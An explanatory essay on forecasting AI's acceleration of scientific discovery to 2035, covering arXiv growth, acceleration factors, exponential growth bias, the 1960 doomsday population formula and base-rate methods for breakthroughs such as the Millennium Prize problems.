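# Forecasting how fast AI will speed up scientific discovery to 2035

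## What a forecast of scientific discovery has to predict

A forecast of AI-enabled scientific discovery is an estimate of how much new knowledge research will produce by some date, such as 2035, if artificial intelligence does a growing part of the work. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that progress would become much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, repeated that prediction to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and told them that the speed-up had begun. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a stake in the answer. Economists care about the question because they count scientific discovery among the main sources of long-run growth.

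As of December 2026, AI systems work at nearly every stage of research, though they do little of the physical handling of materials. Programs that learn patterns from scientific data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are routine tools. Chatbots and coding agents search the literature, write code and analyse data. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes two teams of AI agents, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that propose hypotheses, design experiments to test them and change direction after seeing the results. A third system, Biomni, planned a complete gene-editing experiment in July 2026 and left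 only the bench work to people. AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where its proofs have solved problems that had been open for decades. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed over 600 scientists. Nearly half use AI every day, and on average they report saving just under seven hours a week. According to *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), people still choose the problem, judge the evidence and answer for the result.

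### Papers, discoveries and discoveries in use

Statements about the pace of science often fail to distinguish between research output, discoveries and discoveries in use. Research output is whatever researchers produce, such as papers, datasets, predictions and hypotheses. A discovery is a result that proves to be new and correct, and a breakthrough is a discovery that specialists in the field judge to settle a major problem or open a new line of work. A discovery in use is one that has moved beyond the laboratory, such as a drug that a regulator has approved.

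The best monthly figures on output come from arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers post papers before journal review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The monthly total took about eight years to double, then about two years to double again. Boboris, writing for arXiv, names AI tools as one cause because they make parts of research faster and easier. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

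This doubling is not evidence that discoveries doubled. Gault (2026) reported that arXiv's volunteer moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", in which authors slice one study into several articles. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a fairly small share of authors submitted a large number of the weak papers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that the total still rose, to a record 42,152 in October. Avasthi objects that the cap ties the number of papers to the hours moderators can spare, regardless of how much science is being done. Anyone who tracks progress by counting papers now has to correct for easier writing, which raises the count, and for arXiv's rules, which limit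 it.

AI can produce more correct results without producing more discoveries. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a toolkit for exact calculations that the physicist Matthew Schwartz built with Claude. Claude connected the toolkit to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but at first "scientifically unremarkable", so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work toward questions they cared about.

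AlphaFold was an important breakthrough, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the number of protein structures it has predicted is a poor measure of its importance. Its public database offers 200 million predicted structures. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of determining one structure by x-ray crystallography at about $100,000, with years of work in some cases. Multiplying the two figures would value the database at $20 trillion. That is far too high, because a predicted structure is not equivalent to a measured one and few laboratories would have paid to measure most of those proteins.

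The practical use of discoveries lags even further behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems can propose many new drug molecules, but the clinical trials that show whether the molecules work are still expensive and take years.

### Basic terms

Six terms recur in forecasts of every kind.

- A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened, per unit of time or per attempt. A field that settled four major problems in forty years has a base rate of one per decade.
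- A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate. For a famous conjecture it could be every problem on a published list, or only those on which mathematicians had already made headway.
- An acceleration factor is the rate of discovery with AI divided by the rate expected without it. Six breakthroughs in a decade that would otherwise have brought two give a factor of three.
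- A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. A laboratory with room for ten experiments a month runs ten, whether twelve hypotheses are waiting or a thousand.
- Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. At 10 per cent a year, 100 becomes 110 and then 121.
- Doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. At 10 per cent a year it is about 7.3 years.

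The arXiv figures illustrate several of these. From 2016 to 2024, September submissions grew by an average of 9.6 per cent a year, doubling about every seven and a half years. From 2024 to 2026 they grew by 40 per cent a year, doubling in just over two years. If the earlier rate had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, and it actually received 1.6 times that number. If AI caused the whole excess, 1.6 would be the acceleration factor for papers, though not for discoveries. The 24,700 is itself an estimate, because nobody can observe what submissions would have been in 2026 without AI.

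The same difficulty affects the most discussed acceleration factor of late 2026, which concerns research on AI itself. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) put Anthropic's pace of development at about twice that of a year earlier, citing an analysis by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of the estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 and the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. Programmers were already using AI in those months, so a comparison with no AI at all might yield a higher factor. But METR says only that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and leaving out the rest would lower the factor. Anthropic's own safety policy uses another baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much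 (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), so a factor measured against it is not directly comparable with METR's.

### How to read a linear and a logarithmic axis

Most forecasts come with a chart, and the choice of vertical axis changes how the same numbers look. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the step from 10,000 to 20,000 is as tall as the step from 30,000 to 40,000. A logarithmic axis has no zero, and equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10,000 to 20,000 is as tall as the step from 20,000 to 40,000. The value halfway between gridlines at 10,000 and 100,000 is about 31,600, but a reader used to linear charts would guess 55,000.

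Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because growth by a constant percentage covers the same distance on the axis every year. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The line bends upward when the percentage rises and flattens when it falls, although the quantity may still grow by a larger amount each year while the line flattens.

On a logarithmic axis with ten centimetres for each factor of ten, the arXiv figures rise 3.2 centimetres in the eight years to 2024 and 2.9 centimetres in the next two. The line becomes nearly four times as steep, so one exponential curve cannot fit the whole decade. On a linear axis the line would also get much steeper, but readers would have trouble telling whether the growth rate had changed or steady exponential growth had continued.

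### The parts of a forecast

A forecast of discovery has to predict how fast the field would produce results without AI, how much AI will multiply that rate, and how long it will take before the results count. The delay is easy to overlook, but in a forecast that runs only to 2035, it can matter more than the multiplier.

Take an invented field that makes one breakthrough every two years. Suppose that AI triples the rate at the start of 2027 and holds it there. By the end of 2035, nine years later, the field has made 13.5 breakthroughs instead of 4.5. Now suppose that each one needs D years to reach use. For the first D years, only breakthroughs from before the speed-up arrive, at 0.5 a year. For the remaining 9 − D years the newer ones arrive, at 1.5 a year:

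breakthroughs reaching use = 0.5 × D + 1.5 × (9 − D)

| Delay (D) | Reaching use 2027–2035, with AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 12.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 years | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 years | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

If results take eight years to come into use, tripling discovery raises the number in use by about a fifth. This delay varies widely between fields. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Hall draws this contrast in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, based on an interview with Codreanu.

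AI may also lengthen the delay. About 44 per cent of the 637 scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, to stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. The survey recruited through online panels, as Hall notes, so it may overrepresent heavy users of AI. Still, if ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them, the delay grows with the multiplier, and the table above is too optimistic.

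A forecaster also has to define in advance what counts as the predicted event. Forecasting tournaments do this with resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether an event has happened. Nobody can score the prediction "AI will cure a major disease by 2035" without knowing which diseases qualify and how much AI has to contribute.

### Four methods

Forecasters can estimate the rate of discovery without AI by counting past breakthroughs. This requires little more than a list with dates, but the estimate depends heavily on which discoveries they count, and they can't use history before AI to measure how much AI multiplies the rate.

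Forecasters can extend trends in AI capability to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, assuming present growth continues. To predict discoveries from test scores and task lengths, they also need some account of how research works.

A production model of research treats discovery as the product of many tasks, some of which AI can do, and calculates how total output changes when those tasks become faster. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) combined such a model with an analysis of 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the results for statistics and computer science were about twice the research output with present AI capabilities, and up to 15 or 16 times if AI took over every non-physical step. The study presents these as scenarios that follow from its assumptions, not as predictions.

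Experts can offer judgements where data run out, for example on how quickly regulators will adapt, but their survey answers need careful reading. In the study by Liao and colleagues, 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. The respondents were academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and their answer doesn't show how large an increase they expected.

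### Views on 2035

Expectations for 2035 range from a century of progress in ten years to gradual change held back by institutions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*), which implies an acceleration factor between 5 and 20. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI" (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the claim to technology in general and suggests that the acceleration may begin before 2030 if AI can substitute for human researchers by then. The starting date matters as much as the factor. A tenfold rate from the start of 2030 would bring 60 years' worth of progress by the end of 2035, while the same rate from the start of 2034 would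 bring only 20. Smith (2026), in *Love it or loathe it, AI is birthing a golden age*, already sees signs of faster science but thinks it is far too early to tell how much AI will add to the economy's productivity growth. Those who expect gradual change stress the steps that AI has barely touched. Stanford HAI finds that in field after field AI can propose more than scientists can feasibly test, and Codreanu and colleagues expect the eventual gain to depend on how much research institutions invest in closing that gap.

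## Why exponential growth looks vertical ahead and flat behind

Exponential growth always looks steep ahead and flat behind to people in the middle of it. People often use this point to defend predictions such as a century of progress in ten years, which are hard to believe when one year is usually much like the next. But it supports such forecasts less than it seems to.

### Origin of the saying

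In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that people forecast by extending the present pace of change, which he called the "intuitive linear" view, while technology grows exponentially. Any short stretch of an exponential curve is nearly straight, so recent change seems steady, and the earliest part is so flat that it seems to show no trend. Kurzweil described the "singularity" he predicted, a period of change too rapid for unaided humans to follow, as the nearly vertical phase of the curve. He added that growth stays finite even then and that the curve has no mathematical break.

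In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban illustrated this idea with a drawing of a stick figure standing on a graph of human progress against time, just before the line shoots up. A second drawing leaves out everything to the figure's right, because nobody can see the future, so only the gentle slope behind the figure remains. Other sites shared the drawings, including Futurist Gerd in *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015).

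The current wording comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the curve of technological progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asked readers to imagine being told in 2020 that something close to artificial general intelligence would exist by 2025, then to compare that with how the five years had actually felt. The essay also declared that the takeoff of AI had begun, and *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reported that people hotly debated this claim on social media.

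### Why the curve has no special bend

Take a quantity that doubles every year, f(t) = 2^t, and compare its level now with its level s years later:

f(now + s) / f(now) = 2^(now + s) / 2^now = 2^s

A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, whether the starting year is 1925 or 2025. If someone redraws the chart each year and scales the vertical axis to the current level, the curve looks the same every time. Mathematicians call this property self-similarity, and it is why "always" in Altman's line is literally correct for any exponential.

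An exponential curve gets steeper in absolute terms, because each year adds more than the year before, but it has no point at which it turns from flat to steep. Where people see a bend depends on where the chart ends. Suppose a square chart shows twenty years of yearly doubling, and the curve just reaches the top right corner. Its slope reaches 45 degrees 3.8 years before the right-hand edge. That puts the bend in early 2021 on a chart from 2005 to 2025, but in early 2031 on a chart of the same growth from 2015 to 2035, where 2021 looks flat.

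No point on an exponential curve is special, but Urban's figure stands at the bend as if the present were. Kurzweil suggested something similar with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the inventor has about four billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the emperor gets into trouble only in the second half of the board. Kurzweil noted that computing had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings by 2001, which put it at about the halfway point. Yet every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together, so the 33rd is no more special than the 10th. The second half starts there only because a chessboard has 64 squares, and nobody knows how many doublings computing has left.

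### Growth rate, window and axis

The faster a quantity grows, the stronger the contrast between its past and future looks. If today's level is 1 and the quantity grows by a factor of G every ten years, the past ten years added 1 − 1/G and the next ten will add G − 1, which is G times as much.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Added in the past ten years | Added in the next ten years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
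| 2% | 35 years | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| 7.2% | 10 years | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 41% | 2 years | 0.97 | 31 | 32 |
| 100% | 1 year | 0.999 | 1,023 | 1,024 |

An exponential curve looks flat behind and vertical ahead only when the chart covers several doublings. If a quantity doubles every year, its growth over the next decade dwarfs all its earlier growth, as in Urban's drawing. At 2 per cent a year, roughly the pace of a mature economy, the level will be 22 per cent higher in ten years and was 18 per cent lower ten years ago, so the curve looks nearly straight. A chart of 2 per cent growth would have to cover about 350 years in each direction to match what yearly doubling does in ten. Yearly doubling also looks almost straight over a short enough period, since the level is only 5.9 per cent higher a month ahead and 5.6 per cent lower a month back.

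Kurzweil's best-known numbers come from this arithmetic. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring almost a thousand times as much change as the twentieth. That ratio follows from the assumed doubling time, since ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. In a lecture four years later, *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2005) recommended studying the last twenty years to judge the next ten. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the last twenty years brought three-quarters as much change as the next ten will, while the last ten brought half as much, so looking back twenty years removes part of the underestimate. The rule is nearly useless for something that doubles every year, because all its past change adds up to about a thousandth of the next decade's.

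How steep growth looks depends as much on the axis as on the time window. If a linear axis has to fit ten more years of yearly doubling, today's level is a fifth of a millimetre above the bottom of a chart 20 centimetres tall, so the past looks flat. If the chart stops at the present and the past fills its height, the curve climbs steeply again, and the most recent year accounts for half of the rise. On a logarithmic axis, yearly doubling is a straight line, so neither decade looks flat or vertical.

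### Experiments on judging exponential growth

Most people who continue an exponential series by intuition expect far too little growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and asked for its value five years later. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct figure and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

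In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported that people typically answer as if they were continuing the series exponentially with less than a fifth of the true exponent. Starting from 148, a fifth of the exponent gives about 400, while even a straight line through the last two values would reach 613. Longer series did not improve the answers. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw a decreasing quantity.

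The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman extended the subject to household finance in 2009. They used the term exponential growth bias for people's widespread habit of treating exponential growth as if it were linear when they judge it without calculating. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of later research, uses the same definition. The bias leads borrowers to underestimate the interest rate that a set of loan payments implies, and savers to underestimate what an investment will be worth. Stango and Zinman found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less.

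In late March 2020, during the pandemic, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested whether people underestimate exponential growth less when it is described by its doubling time. They asked 227 students in Switzerland, none of them in mathematics, science or engineering, how many infections a country with 974 would have in 30 days. One group read that infections grew by 26 per cent a day, and the other that they doubled every three days. The two descriptions are equivalent, and the correct answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Ninety per cent of the first group answered too low, compared with 67 per cent of the second.

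The groups probably differed because a doubling time lets readers count doublings. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and anyone who knows that ten doublings multiply a number by roughly a thousand can get close to a million. A reader who sees "26 per cent a day" has no such shortcut. Adding 26 per cent of the original 974 each day gives about 8,600, which is close to that group's median. At slower growth, the groups still differed, but the bias was smaller. With a doubling time of eight days, the median was 15,000, slightly above the correct answer of about 13,000.

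Schonger and Sele also asked participants how many infections the country would avoid if it cut daily growth from 26 to 9 per cent. Participants underestimated the benefit even more than one would expect from their other answers. Anyone estimating what AI will add to science must also judge the effect of a change in a growth rate.

Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. More than four-fifths of the Swiss students thought that most other participants would answer too low. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their own answers. They also distinguish arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from errors caused by misunderstanding exponential growth.

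People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when they see it on a chart. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots by pointing or by naming a number. Participants extended straight trends accurately but placed noisy exponential ones too low with both methods.

These results fit poorly with Altman's claim that exponential growth looks vertical ahead. People who rely on intuition expect the future to continue the present in a nearly straight line. Growth looks vertical only to those who calculate it or see it charted. The experiments are also a limited guide to forecasting, because the experimenter decides that the growth will continue. Outside the laboratory, many trends level off, so a low guess can be sensible. Still, the experiments show that a forecaster who has a growth rate should calculate its consequences, preferably from the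 doubling time, rather than trust an impression of them.

### Habituation and hindsight

A chart of past exponential growth need not look flat, so people must remember it as flat at least partly for psychological reasons. One reason is that they get used to progress. Altman describes how people go quickly from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. Kurzweil had already observed more generally that people adapt to the pace of change and that their most recent experience dominates their memory. Each year then looks ordinary compared with the one before, even if both are far from the starting point.

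People also reconstruct past exponential growth as if it were linear. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues gave Americans the number of coronavirus cases and asked them to estimate the numbers for the preceding days and predict those for the coming days. The participants perceived the growth "in largely linear terms", according to the original study as quoted in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which replicated the work with students. In the second experiment in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers and colleagues told half of the participants that cases kept doubling every three days, and those participants' estimates of the past week followed the true curve more closely.

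Hindsight adds a further distortion. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and judged how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who knew an outcome judged it more likely than those who did not. In the same way, a technical advance that few people expected in 2020 may look like the obvious next step by 2025. The remedy is to compare events with forecasts written and dated beforehand.

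Zvi Mowshowitz disputed that people have got used to AI. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, he argued that people mostly ignore what the systems can do because they are busy, and that even he had not found time to learn what the latest models made possible. If he is right, the recent past felt calm partly because people had left much of the new capability unused, and that calm would be a poor guide to how life will feel once they use it.

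### Hyperbolic growth and the 1960 doomsday formula

On an exponential curve the vertical stretch is an effect of scale. Some growth, however, really does become vertical. The simplest case is hyperbolic growth:

x(t) = C / (T − t)

Here C is a constant and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and x grows without limit. The growth rate is 1/(T − t) a year, or 2 per cent when 50 years remain and 10 per cent when 10 years remain. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. Starting 50 years before T, the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many of them fit before T. "Now" no longer cancels out of the calculation, because the growth rate depends on the time left before T.

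The table compares this curve with steady exponential growth. Both start from 1 with growth of 2 per cent a year.

| Years from now | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 45 | 2.44 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.69 | infinite |

For ten years the exponential and hyperbolic curves differ by less than 3 per cent, which is within the error of many economic and scientific statistics. If Kurzweil's forecast is right, how will anyone know that the world is on the path to much higher growth until that growth has almost arrived (Econlib, 2005)? The best available answer is to track the growth rate, which stays constant on an exponential curve but rises from the start on a hyperbolic one, though at first by amounts that are hard to separate from noise.

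Feedback can produce this kind of growth. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, summarises Urban's essay as the story of an AI that improves its own intelligence, with each leap larger and quicker than the last. If the first leap takes one year, and each leap doubles the AI's ability and takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many leaps fit into two years. Altman describes similar loops, including AI that speeds up AI research and robots that build more robots. These loops could raise the growth rate, though he also claims in the same essay that progress follows one smooth exponential.

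A growth rate can keep rising without the quantity ever becoming infinite. Kurzweil calculated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth. Such a curve has a finite value at every date, but it is not self-similar, because later decades contain more doublings than earlier ones.

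The most famous hyperbolic forecast concerns the number of people on Earth. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published in *Science* a paper entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They reasoned that animals compete for limited food, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment. On that assumption the growth rate rises with population. They fitted the resulting formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

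population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical deviation from the data was only about 7 per cent. The predicted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon could have done so to within 30. The paper was partly a joke, assuring readers that their descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". It was also meant as an argument for limiting births.

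| Mid-year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the population exceeded the formula's predictions. Stuart Umpleby reported this in *Science* in 1987, in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found the population still ahead in 1994, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. According to mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?*, it stopped being ahead around 2000. On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over 8 billion people.

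The growth rate showed that the formula was failing much earlier than the total did. The formula requires growth of 1.6 per cent a year in 1965, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined, falling below the required rate in the mid-1970s. The total stayed above the formula's prediction for about two more decades only because of the lead it had built up. Anyone who compared totals in 1987 would have judged the formula a success, although the mechanism behind it had already stopped working.

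Mokslasplius.lt attributes the formula's failure to the lack of any resource limit in the model. Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking outlet, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling birth rates, which fits the record better, since the world did not run out of food. Greater wealth and knowledge no longer led people to have more children, so the feedback the formula depended on stopped. The essay broadcast by the SSC Podcast (2019) treats the episode as a cancelled singularity. The case shows that a formula can fit two thousand years of data and still fail within a few decades. It does not show that feedback in AI must fail, because machines that do research would not depend on birth rates.

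### The saying as evidence for a forecast

An exponential curve looks flat in the past and steep in the future whatever its growth rate and whatever date it is viewed from, provided that the chart covers enough doublings. This impression doesn't favour one forecast over another, because evidence does so only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. A forecaster who expects AI to double the pace of discovery by 2035 and one who expects it to multiply the pace by twenty can both draw a chart with this shape.

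The growth rate therefore has to come from measurement, and people can argue over what to measure. *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), asked whether Kurzweil's trends could predict anything or merely connected arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and that no machine of 1901 could compete on price and performance with one of 2001. That is a good answer for computers, whose price and speed anyone can check. It is less convincing for "paradigm shifts", because somebody has to decide which events qualify, and a historian who remembers recent events in more detail will find more of them in recent years.

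The picture also does not show whether growth will continue. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so growth would look flat behind and vertical ahead to someone on that curve too. A smooth record does not rule out a jump next year either, since several past technologies advanced suddenly after years of gradual improvement.

Altman uses the saying mainly to predict how change will feel. He expects living through it to be "impressive but manageable", because the singularity happens bit by bit. Self-similarity supports part of this, because an exponential curve rises by the same percentage every year, but the absolute increase keeps growing. With yearly doubling, each year adds as much as all previous history. One of Kurzweil's examples suggests that the absolute amounts matter. In the 1980s, the general public did not notice when the internet grew from 20,000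 to 80,000 nodes in two years, but everyone noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time.

Mowshowitz accepted that calm at this stage is "how exponentials work" but wrote that he had no idea where the expectation of "manageable" came from. He argued that the lack of harm so far has no bearing on how hard the singularity will hit when it comes. He also rejected Altman's appeal to past adaptation, since people adapted to tools that they controlled, and AI may come to do everything better than they can. In his example, chess programs overtook human players, then for a short time a human and a program together could beat a program alone, until the human had nothing left to add. This could happen even if the programs improved smoothly throughout, because a smooth rise in capability can have abrupt consequences when it crosses a threshold that matters to people.

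A forecaster can check only the dated predictions in Altman's essay. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. The first prediction has come true, most clearly in mathematics.

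## How often breakthroughs happen: computing a base rate

To estimate the chance of a breakthrough from past ones, a forecaster chooses a reference class, counts the events in it, divides by the time in which they could have happened, and converts that rate into a probability. For a forecast to 2035, the forecaster must also decide whether AI has made the past rate obsolete.

### From a count to a probability

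To compute a base rate, a forecaster must first define a breakthrough. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing et al., 2026) distinguishes two definitions common in research on science. One defines a breakthrough as the first meaningful combination of previously unconnected ideas, which is visible in the literature immediately. The other judges a breakthrough by later citations, so forecasters can't apply it to recent work. Many published base rates come from mathematics because lists of open problems avoid much of this difficulty. Each problem is on record before its solution, and specialists usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

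The next step is to add up the exposure, which is the time during which an event could have happened, summed over all members of the class. Ten problems that stay open for twenty years make 200 problem-years. The number of events divided by the exposure is the rate, λ, and the probability of at least one event in the next t years is:

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

If we divide the t years into n short slices, the chance that nothing happens in one slice is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt). At a base rate of one breakthrough per decade, a field averages 0.9 breakthroughs in nine years, but the probability of at least one is 59 per cent, not 90, because some nine-year periods contain more than one.

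The formula holds if the rate stays constant and one event doesn't change the probability of the next. The second condition often fails in research, because a new method may solve several problems in quick succession.

### The Millennium Prize Problems in mid-2025

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven prize problems in 2000. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers of 2002 and 2003. Six problems had been open for 25 years since the announcement and one for about three, which makes 153 problem-years:

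rate per problem = 1 / 153 = 0.0065 a year

rate for the six left = 6 / 153 = 0.039 a year

within 5 years: 1 − exp(−0.039 × 5) = 18%

within 15 years: 1 − exp(−0.039 × 15) = 44%

In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize and put their average age at roughly 100 years. One solution in 700 problem-years gives the remaining six a combined rate of 0.0086 solutions a year, or about a 4 per cent chance of at least one solution in five years and 12 per cent in fifteen.

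His average is reasonable. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, the Riemann hypothesis from 1859, the Poincaré conjecture from 1904, the Hodge conjecture from 1950, Yang–Mills theory from 1954, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture from 1965 and P versus NP from 1971. Together they had accumulated 728 problem-years by 2025. That total is somewhat too high, because the Clay Institute's question about the Navier–Stokes equations is more recent than the equations themselves.

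The same seven problems and one solution give rates that differ about fourfold, depending on when the count starts. Counting from when each problem was posed gives too low a rate. The institute chose problems that were still open in 2000, so the years before then could not contain a solution. The count includes those years but leaves out comparable problems that mathematicians solved in the meantime. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, would have been an obvious candidate for the list if Andrew Wiles had not proved it in the 1990s.

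Starting in 2000 avoids that bias but leaves very little data. With one event in 153 problem-years, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the five-year probability runs from 0.5 to 66 per cent, which includes Mayland's 4 per cent.

Both figures count solutions by anyone. AI had solved none of the problems by mid-2025, so neither figure is a base rate for solutions by AI. They also don't measure official recognition. Mayland points out that the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. A question about recognition by the end of 2030 therefore covers only solutions published by the end of 2028. Counting from 2000, that lowers the probability from 19 to 13 per cent. The probability is lower still if recognition takes longer than two years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, which took the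 institute seven.

### When there are few events or none

If an event has never happened, its measured rate is zero, and the formula above gives it no chance of ever happening. Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a related problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Under his rule of succession, after S successes in T trials, the probability of success in the next trial is (S + 1) / (T + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

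Laplace's rule works for trials that come in natural units, such as patients in a study, but it fails for stretches of time because the result depends on how the time is divided. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, or about 67 per cent. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 per cent. At least one of them must be wrong, since they have the same evidence.

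Sevilla and Erdil solve this by putting the uncertainty on the rate λ itself. They begin with a prior proportional to 1/λ, which stays the same whether one measures time in days or decades. After S events in T years, the estimate of λ follows a gamma distribution, a standard curve for an unknown positive quantity, with mean S/T. Averaging exp(−λt) over that curve gives the probability of no event in the next t years:

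P(no event) = ∫ exp(−λt) × [T^S × λ^(S−1) × exp(−λT) / Γ(S)] dλ = (T / (T + t))^S

Here Γ(S) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With S = 0, the formula again predicts with certainty that nothing will happen, so they recommend adding one virtual event and using the exponent S + 1. The exponent stays at S if the forecaster deliberately started the observation period at the first event, because that event was bound to be in the data and so carries no information.

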